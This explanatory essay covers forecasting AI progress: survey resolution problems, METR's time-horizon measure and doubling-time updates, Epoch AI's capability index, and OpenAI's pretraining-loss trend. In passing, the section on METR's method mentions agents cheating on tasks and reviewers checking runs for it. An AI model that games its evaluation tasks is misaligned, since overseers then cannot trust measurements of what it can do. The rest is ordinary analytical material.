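A company can announce a new model while a survey is still open. In this survey, 138 people forecast before o3 was announced and 275 forecast after. The earlier group's median FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 was already too low by the end of 2024. In Epoch AI's analysis, that median was around 30 points below the final score, and the later group's was around 10 points above it. The overall median of 40% was almost exactly right, but only because the two groups' errors offset each other.

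In 2026, a new result again came out while a survey was open. FRI began the survey on April 20 and included a question about METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, with a starting value of 1.5 hours. METR added a result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on May 8, before the survey closed, according to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Recording the date of each forecast, as AI Digest did, at least makes it possible to compare forecasters who had the same information.

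A company can drop or redefine the measure that a question depends on. OpenAI used to rate its models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk, and the 2025 survey asked whether each rating would rise. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped rating persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs, so the organizers couldn't resolve that question. OpenAI also redefined the category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In May, AI Digest said it would leave the question about that category unresolved too, but the final results count it as a yes because GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the old definition of high risk.

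That decision greatly affects the forecasters' score. The median forecast was 30% for the question AI Digest had planned to drop, 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for model autonomy, and all three resolved yes. The average Brier score of these medians is 0.26, slightly worse than always forecasting 50%. Without the first question, it would be 0.14.

Sometimes nobody runs the whole benchmark. The RE-Bench question covered all seven of the benchmark's original problems, each scored so that the starting code gets 0 and an expert's reference solution gets 1. The final figure of 1.13 was Gemini 3 Pro's score on only five of them. The estimated maximum score ranges from 1.25 to 2.53 across problems, so the maximum average over five could be anywhere from 1.54 to 2.03, depending on which two are missing. Epoch AI also thought that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if someone had tested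 them. Because the true best score is unknown, the median forecast of 1.1 may be less accurate than its closeness to 1.13 suggests.

A benchmark can also change during the year. OSWorld tests whether AI can carry out simple tasks on a computer, such as adding page numbers to a document. Its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages. A December score therefore doesn't come from quite the same test as the starting value.

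The last problem is saturation, when scores get so high that a benchmark no longer separates the best models. The 2026 survey's choice of FrontierMath Tier 4 should have made this less likely. At some point after a trader in the 2026 Manifold market put the best score so far at 42%, traders gave only a 4% chance to a final score of 90% or more. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98%. Scores also rose quickly on the games benchmark, from below 1% for every leading system at its launch to 62.7% for Astra.

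Because benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, a forecaster who predicts 90% can be at most 10 points too low, however capable AI becomes, but up to 90 points too high. Average signed error will therefore tend to understate how much forecasters underestimated progress on saturated benchmarks. The organizers of the next survey also have to find a harder test, which makes errors difficult to compare between years.

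### From short questions to long ones

Few people care about a FrontierMath score for its own sake. The hope is that it can serve as an indicator, a near-term result that should change one's view of a more important outcome. How much it should change that view depends on conditional probabilities, which are probabilities that assume some other event has happened. If H is the important outcome and E is the near-term event, then

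P(H) = P(E) × P(H if E) + P(not E) × P(H if not E)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance to human-level AI by 2035 and a 60% chance to an AI system scoring above 80% on a benchmark this year. She would raise her 2035 estimate to 50% if a system passes 80% and lower it to 25% if none does. These estimates are consistent, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4. The benchmark is a useful indicator for her because either result would change her 2035 estimate substantially. If the results would only move it to 41% or 38.5%, she would learn almost nothing about 2035 from the benchmark, even if she forecast it perfectly.

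Most surveys collect P(E) without the other two probabilities. For example, in FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The forecast was much too low, but we can't tell from it how much sooner those experts should now expect AI to automate research.

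There is little evidence so far that accuracy on short-term questions shows whose long-term forecasts to trust. FRI's 2022 tournament found no such evidence for views of risk, and the 2025 survey gave a similar result for predicted dates. Respondents who expected AI to surpass humans at every cognitive task by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions, while those who expected it later averaged 0.059. Higher scores are better, but individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, and a gap this small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

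The AI Futures Project observed that the survey's forecasters had been about right on benchmarks and had a median date of 2030 for human-level AI. It called the inference that AI is therefore on track for 2030 naive. The forecasters with later dates did just as well on benchmarks, so the same reasoning would support their dates too.

Epoch AI's explanation is that people can agree about benchmarks but disagree about what the scores mean. It contrasts Lifland, whose median for human-level AI was then around 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the startup Mechanize, who has argued that it is several decades away. They disagree largely about how well benchmark scores track progress toward human-level AI, and another year of accurate benchmark forecasts would do little to settle that. Epoch AI recommends collecting more data on AI's real-world effects, so that forecasters can extrapolate from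 measures closer to the important outcomes. Besides benchmarks and revenue, the 2026 survey includes a question on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up work.

Forecasters can link benchmark scores to human-level AI with conditional questions, such as how likely human-level AI is by 2035 if the best score passes 80% this year. But nobody can grade the answer until 2035, and then only if the score did pass 80%. Forecasters could instead link a benchmark to something that resolves a year or two later, such as revenue, which would at least test whether benchmark scores predict anything beyond other benchmark scores.

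Conditional questions used to be expensive because human forecasters had to work through every branch. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialized AI forecasters can now do this cheaply, and that they equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. But about a year earlier, FRI found that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 thought the AIs still trailed top superforecasters on these questions, and expected a better measurement within a few months.

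Alexander also warns that a conditional forecast doesn't establish cause. A party might win an election because the economy is already bad, and its victory would then predict a bad economy without causing one. This matters to someone choosing a policy, but much less to someone choosing an indicator, because a high benchmark score can be good evidence that human-level AI is near without causing it.

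FRI is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game, to study whether AI forecasters can tell causes from correlations. Researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see how the outcomes differ. These experiments can't show whether FrontierMath scores are a good indicator of human-level AI.

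## METR's time horizon as a trend to extrapolate

METR designed the time horizon partly because benchmarks were saturating faster and faster. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) also complained that many benchmarks used artificial problems or problems picked because current models failed them, and that there was no common unit for comparing models as different as GPT-2 and o1. The time horizon put models released since 2019 on one scale of minutes and hours, which gave forecasters a trend to extrapolate. Kwa, West and colleagues did not present it as a correction for forecasts that had been too slow.

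### From task times to a time horizon

The first version used 170 tasks. Of these, 66 were single steps of software work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of file names. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that take from one minute to about 30 hours. Looking up a fact on Wikipedia takes one minute, for example, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. The remaining seven were RE-Bench research problems that take about eight hours each. Software scores all the answers.

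METR measures how long tasks take by timing skilled professionals, who have about five years of experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives very slow attempts less influence than an ordinary average would. If METR has no reliable human time for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.

AI agents then attempt the same tasks, six times each in METR's current procedure. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the probability of success, p, from the human time, t. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

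log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β is the amount by which the log odds fall each time the task doubles in length. To get the time horizon at a success rate q, one sets p to q and solves for t:

log₂(h) = (α − log(q / (1 − q))) / β

At a 50% success rate, the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80%, the odds are 4 to 1, and the horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of 2^(1.39/β).

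Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of one hour and β is 0.6. On this curve, the agent has a 77% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 23% chance of completing a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon is about 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found roughly the same ratio.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run by itself. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. A 50% success rate also doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance on every task of that length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

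The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, using only models that were among the best when they came out:

log₂(h) = a + d / D

Here d is the release date in months and D is the doubling time. After T months, the horizon should have grown by a factor of 2^(T/D).

In March 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes, and the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 80% horizon had been doubling at nearly the same rate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) put the 80% horizon at about a quarter of the 50% horizon, or two doublings behind. On that trend, a new agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that an agent in early 2025, 14 months before, could do half the time.

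### How the doubling time fell

METR released a second version, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total to 228. Most of the removed or revised tasks had confusing instructions, scoring errors or easy ways to cheat. For models released since 2023, the new doubling time was 131 days, or 4.3 months.

The change from seven months to 4.3 combines two changes of method. Over the whole period from 2019, METR still got a doubling time of 196 days. On the old tasks, starting the trend line in 2023 shortened that to 165 days, and the new tasks shortened it further to 131. So about 30 of the 65 days came from the starting date and 35 from the tasks. The new tasks made the line steeper by lowering the estimates for two versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, and raising the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly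 different mix of difficulty, in which case they also measure something slightly different.

A good reason to start the trend in 2023 is that a line from 2019 joins the horizons of the oldest models, which come almost entirely from one set of tasks, to those of recent models, which come almost entirely from another. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a retitled version of the original paper, reports that GPT-3 succeeded at 65% of the tasks that take seconds and none of the HCAST tasks, while GPT-4 succeeded at 98% and 23%.

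In November 2026 METR updated the measure again, and the doubling time came out at about 3.6 months. Small changes in this number have large effects on a forecast:

| Doubling time | Growth over two years | A one-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (March 2025) | about 11 times | 11 hours |
| 4.3 months (January 2026, models since 2023) | about 48 times | 48 hours |
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | about 100 times | 100 hours |

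METR's confidence interval for the 131-day doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, which corresponds to growth of anywhere from 23 to 113 times over two years. The November figure of about 110 days falls inside that interval, so it isn't clear evidence that progress sped up during 2026. In the January version, the doubling time for models released since 2024 was already 89 days.

### Running out of long tasks

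A time horizon has no upper limit, unlike a percentage score, but METR can only measure it accurately with tasks that the agent fails about half the time. By early 2026, METR had few such tasks left. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) counted 19 software engineering tasks in METR's suite with estimated lengths of more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

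METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is over 12 times the lower bound. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, that gap represents more than 15 months of progress, so the estimate could hardly show whether the model was ahead of or behind the trend.

METR's human times were also least reliable for the longest tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of them, down from six. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

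On March 3, METR corrected a modeling mistake involving regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. The correction lowered the February estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon from 14.5 hours to about 12 hours, a small change compared with the confidence interval.

The 50% and 80% horizons had also moved apart. Before the correction, METR gave Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of about one hour, which was a fourteenth of its 50% horizon. For earlier models, the ratio was about a fifth. Part of the difference may come from METR's practice of fitting a separate β for each agent. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, compared this with a version, first tried in work for METR, in which all agents share one β. The shared version predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures. It also makes the ratio between the two horizons the same for every agent.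 A forecaster who cares about 80% reliability could therefore get quite different dates from the same test results, depending on how β is fitted.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, called even the expanded suite "nearly saturated". When METR added the Mythos preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Anyone extending the trend had to decide whether to include the newest models. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, leaves out models with 50% horizons above 16 hours and then extends the trend to tasks of a day, a week, a month and a year. The excluded points are the noisiest but also the highest, so if growth is speeding up, a line fitted without them will be too flat. The paper's error bands come from resampling the models and don't include the uncertainty in METR's tasks, a limitation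 stated in the paper.

### The November 2026 update

METR published its next version on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite and tasks that are more open-ended.

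Growth continued on tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The same report gives a doubling time of 3.6 months.

The results were weaker on tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which its researchers then scored. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

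METR had already been moving toward a wider range of tests. METR (2026) used five tasks to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another used a collection of conceptual arguments that people had rated.

Models are improving at judgment too. METR rated the best evaluation designs by recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas it rated the best designs by models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". METR's staff still found none of the designs useful, so the bar must be lower than practical usefulness.

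One explanation for the gap is how companies train models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, so it works well in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where success is poorly defined or takes months to confirm. OpenAI reported the same week that its models did worse on real tasks assigned by its employees than on the tasks in METR's original suite, which are easier to check.

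Forecasters can't extrapolate these results as they can the time horizon, because two ratings of "below" or "above" a bar, made a year apart, don't give a growth rate. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been skeptical of forecasts of rapid AI progress, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them. The lack of a trend matters most for predicting when AI will automate AI research, a subject that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses more directly.

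### Do the tasks represent real work?

Critics of the time horizon have long objected that METR's tasks are tidier than real jobs. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

Kwa and colleagues tested this objection in three ways. First, they rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the task is novel or the environment changes during the task. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, but their performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks.

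Second, METR repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems with estimates of how long each takes to fix. The time horizon again grew exponentially and doubled even faster. METR suspected that the time estimates were too low for the easier problems, which would exaggerate the growth.

The third test used a small number of real problems in METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the code's maintainers did. The agents' results matched their measured horizons only if METR used the contractors' time as the length of each task. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one a new hire could do in two hours. An employee who already knows the project might need only a few minutes.

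METR has also found that AI performance is substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when an automatic scorer does. In fields other than software, it found similar exponential growth in time horizons, but at very different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

METR agrees with its critics that the number of hours in a time horizon doesn't carry over to most real work, but argues that the growth rate might. Its original experiments could have detected a large difference in growth rates, but METR said they did not rule out meaningfully slower progress on the work needed to automate a software engineer's job.

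*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) disputes both the level and the growth rate of METR's time horizon. Naam calculates that METR-style horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as those based on figures OpenAI published about its internal work, and 41 times as long as those based on similar figures from Google. Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, so the ratios include any error in that conversion.

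Much of the gap could come from whose time is used to measure the tasks. If the companies' figures use the time of employees who know the code, METR's comparison of contractors and maintainers suggests that this alone could produce a 5- to 18-fold difference. This wouldn't explain Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's extended trend would predict. Four months is only about one doubling time, too short to establish a different trend. But if the slower growth continues, METR's defense of the growth rate will fail for the kind of work forecasters care about most.

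### Errors in the human times

The human times are a weak point even within software. In the original study, only 286 of 558 timed attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, and the failures didn't count toward a task's length. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks in the current suite have no valid human time and use an expert's estimate instead.

Whether this affects a forecast depends on the type of error. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. Kwa and colleagues made this argument in 2025, saying that even if their measurements were wrong by a factor of ten, the trend would still lead in under a decade to agents that can do a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

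ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested the argument by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and an error as large as the typical difference between two people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date of any milestone by about five months.

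The doubling time would be wrong if the errors grew with task length. For example, METR may have had stronger professionals attempt the harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and growth look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data and has asked METR for it.

Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem with the scale. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI, but they estimated this relationship from the data. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. An agent therefore needs much less improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 than to go from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

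GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in 2023, so models passed through this easy stretch during the period that gives the shorter doubling times. That could have made the recent trend too steep, but growth didn't slow afterward. On the January 2026 tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes that November. That is 2.4 doublings in nine months, or one every 3.7 months, all beyond the easy stretch.

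### Curves that agree about the past

If the logarithm of the horizon follows a straight line, every doubling takes the same time. Several other curves look almost the same over a few years and then diverge. Suppose two horizons both start at one hour. The first doubles every 4.3 months, while the second takes 4.3 months for its first doubling and 10% less time for each one after that. Three doublings take 12.9 months for the first and 11.7 for the second, a difference that noisy measurements would hide. After 43 months, the first horizon has reached 1,024 hours, about half a year of full-time work. The second has become infinite, because its infinitely many doubling times add up to only 43 months.

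Growth could also be logistic, which means it looks exponential at first and later levels off. METR rejects this curve because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and without one, tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

In reply to the case for faster curves, METR says it tested one, a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. An exponential fitted much better for models released up to March 2025. That test is now out of date, because growth after March 2025 was faster than the exponential predicted. In January 2026, METR noted that the points from 2019 onward fitted a line slightly less well than before.

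A horizon of months may not mean much. METR counts something as a single task only if people can't easily split it into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Cotra, who now works at METR, argues that very few tasks are long in this sense. People normally divide a months-long software project among several workers, though they can't usefully divide the debugging of one failed test. If so, agents that can reliably do two weeks of work might be able to handle projects of any size by splitting them up, which would make their horizon effectively infinite. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly could itself take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a task takes a large team instead of one person.

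### How the projections turned out

Time horizons grew faster than METR's first published trend, in which they doubled every seven months. The table extends that trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon in February 2025 and compares it with METR's later measurements.

| Model | Release | Seven-month trend | Measured 50% horizon (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 3.6 hours (2.0 to 8.0) |
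| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12.2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.1 hours | about 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 6.5 hours | about a work week |

All three confidence intervals lie entirely above the trend, and the gap has grown from a factor of two to about six. The last comparison is rougher because the result for GPT-6 Astra comes from a different set of tasks. These are also successive measurements of one trend, so a single period of faster growth would produce all four misses.

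Kwa and colleagues said in 2025 that growth might have sped up in 2024, but their published projection used the slower long-run rate. They projected that the horizon would reach one month, or 167 working hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. If the horizon was 40 hours in September 2026 and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 167 hours in the spring of 2027, about a year and a half before the early end of that range. Cotra expects the horizon to pass 100 hours by the end of 2026.

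Arguments that the trend was about to change haven't held up well either. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) described having seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a horizon of eight hours by August. METR's estimate for GPT-5 at the time was a little over two hours. After the January 2026 update, *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026.

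## Epoch AI's capability index and the extrapolation of inputs

METR's time horizon comes from one collection of tasks, and its trend becomes hard to measure when models can do nearly all of them. Epoch AI extrapolates the inputs to AI, such as computing power and money, and also combines many benchmarks into an index whose trend can continue after any one benchmark saturates.

### Forecasting from inputs

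Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* forecasts that, if companies keep scaling up, AI investment will reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 and require gigawatts of power. Google DeepMind commissioned the work. The full version, *AI in 2030*, covers computing power, investment, data, hardware and energy, and extrapolates benchmark results to estimate what AI might do in fields such as software engineering and molecular biology. In separate work with the research institute EPRI, Epoch AI forecast that the largest training runs in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. The power such runs need has more than doubled every year, and at that rate it would grow from the low end of the forecast to the high end in less than two years.

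These forecasts can't be checked until 2030, but data on the growth rates behind them is already available. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of almost $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023. OpenAI's compute spending has been growing 3x a year and Anthropic's 4x. At that pace, Anthropic alone would be spending over $100 billion a year by the spring of 2027, so the forecast of "hundreds of billions" for 2030 may be too low.

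Epoch AI's earlier assumption that spending on the largest training run would grow 34% to 91% a year also looks low, since 4x a year is growth of 300%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 4x figure is for a company's total, which includes the cost of serving its users. Still, Epoch AI came much closer than the superforecasters, who expected 6% to 11%.

Chip supply has grown more slowly than spending at these companies. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the growth in new computing capacity at about 2.5x a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. An episode of Epoch AI's podcast opens with the question of whether compute scaling of 5x a year will continue. If the largest training run grew 5x a year while the world's supply grew 2.5x, the run's share of that supply would double every year, which can't go on for long.

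Better algorithms and data also let companies get the same performance from less compute, and these inputs are harder to measure. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with two other estimates, which imply halving times of 6 and 7.5 months.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found a slower rate by experiment. They trained small models with combinations of the public training recipes and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. If those multiply, the total reduction is about 44-fold in six years, or a halving every 13 months. Halving every eight months would have given a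 512-fold reduction. Companies' private methods may be better than public ones, and some improvements may only help at larger scale, but a forecast that relies on an estimate of this rate could be off by a factor of ten after six years.

### How the index links old benchmarks to new ones

Forecasts of inputs do not show what the resulting models can do. For the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks to compare models over periods long enough for single benchmarks to saturate. It uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams.

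In Epoch AI's version, each model has an ability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The model's expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but a model needs to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI.

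Rearranging the formula gives the distance between a model and a benchmark:

C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

Suppose an old benchmark and a new one both have a slope of 0.1. Model A took only the old one, model B took both, and model C took only the new one. To fix the scale, let A's ability be 130.

- A scored 50% on the old benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is also 130.
- B scored 88% on it, which puts B about 20 points higher, at 150.
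- B scored 27% on the new benchmark, so the new benchmark is 10 points harder than B is able, at 160.
- C scored 73% on the new benchmark, which puts C at 170.

The formula also predicts the two scores that nobody measured, which the table marks with "expected".

| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5% (expected) | 130 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 150 |
| C | 98% (expected) | 73% | 170 |

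A and C never took the same test, so the method relies entirely on B to place C 40 points above A. Near the top of a benchmark, a small difference in score implies a large difference in ability. If B had scored 95% on the old benchmark instead of 88%, its ability would come out at 159, and the new benchmark and C would also move up by 9 points.

Epoch AI reduces this problem by estimating all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together from many overlapping results. It also leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%. Because the slopes are unknown, the scale needs two fixed points, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The calculation doesn't use release dates or compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

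### The change of slope in 2024

In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI fitted one line to the non-reasoning models that set ECI records and another to the reasoning models that did. The reasoning line starts nearly 5 points higher and rises 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the non-reasoning line. Going from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI would take a little over two years at 6 points a year and 11 months at 14.

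Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether AI progress had sped up. For each of four capability measures, it fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to earlier data and mainly compared how well they predicted the next six months.

Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall on the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of math benchmarks. Several accelerating curves did almost as well, so the test doesn't show which growth rate to extrapolate. On the fourth measure, based on WeirdML, a single straight line did best. That could be because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setup recent training hasn't focused on, or because there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures on which progress sped up consist mostly of math and programming, where reinforcement learning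 works well.

### Scoring the index's forecast

Epoch AI extended its trend line for reasoning models to January 2027, with a 90% prediction interval for the next record. It used data from September 1, 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5. Epoch AI reported the two later records in the November 11 issue of its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*.

| Model | Trend forecast | 90% interval | Actual ECI |
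|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | about 166 | 162 to 171 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 9, 2026) | 168 | 164 to 174 | 174 |

Both forecasts were too low, by about 3 and 6 points. Fable 5.2 scored at the upper edge of the interval, which outcomes should exceed about one time in 20 if the forecast is calibrated. The trend still did better than a forecast of no change, which would have been too low by 6.5 and 11.5 points. It did far better than the line for non-reasoning models, which would have reached only about 146 by November.

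Two records set two months apart are a small sample, and the scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for Fable 5, for example, extends about 3 points either way. But Epoch AI's central forecast of 169.9 for the end of 2026 is already too low.

The miss may reflect a change at one company. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) argued in late 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, and that the 2024 speedup was OpenAI's. Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled only in late 2025, perhaps because it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later.

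A forecaster who had followed each company separately might have been less surprised by Fable 5.2's score on Epoch AI's capability index. Anthropic's best score rose about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and about 22 points a year from then until Fable 5 in June 2026. Continued growth of 22 points a year would have given about 172 in November, 2 points below Fable 5.2's score. This calculation relies on hindsight, however.

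A capability index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Anthropic keeps its own index, and in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that it differs from Epoch AI's because it contains more coding and agent tasks, while the top ECI scores depend mostly on math. Todd would watch Anthropic's index more closely for signs that AI is speeding up its own development.

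### The break in pretraining loss

Language models learn to predict text during pretraining, the first stage of building them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of how well its models do this, so that AI companies could compare progress and agree on safety standards.

The measure is pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token, meaning a word or piece of a word (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A lower loss is better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had 0.91, and a model at 0.76 began producing major results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for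 the correct token.

METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a line with one bend to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast.

Standard scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past training runs, would have suggested a slowdown. In a common form,

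loss = E + A / (compute)^b

where E is a floor that no amount of compute can get below. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by the same percentage every year. Suppose that part is 0.40 and shrinks by 10% a year. The loss then falls by 0.040 in the first year, 0.036 in the second and 0.032 in the third.

A forecaster who extended the old trend line in February 2026 would have expected the loss to fall by less than 0.02 by November. It fell by about 0.12, which would have taken five years at the old rate, and there was no sign of this acceleration in the earlier data points.

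One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It could then have fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and used its idle compute for larger runs. If so, the loss should soon fall more slowly again. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks any other explanation has to be more convincing. If AI has instead begun to speed up research, the steep decline could continue. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. There is less than a year of data after the bend, which is too little to tell these possibilities apart.

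The bend might also come partly from the measurement. OpenAI used a small set of text from its own code, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph is an artifact. The post calls this possible but doubtful. It adds that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens.

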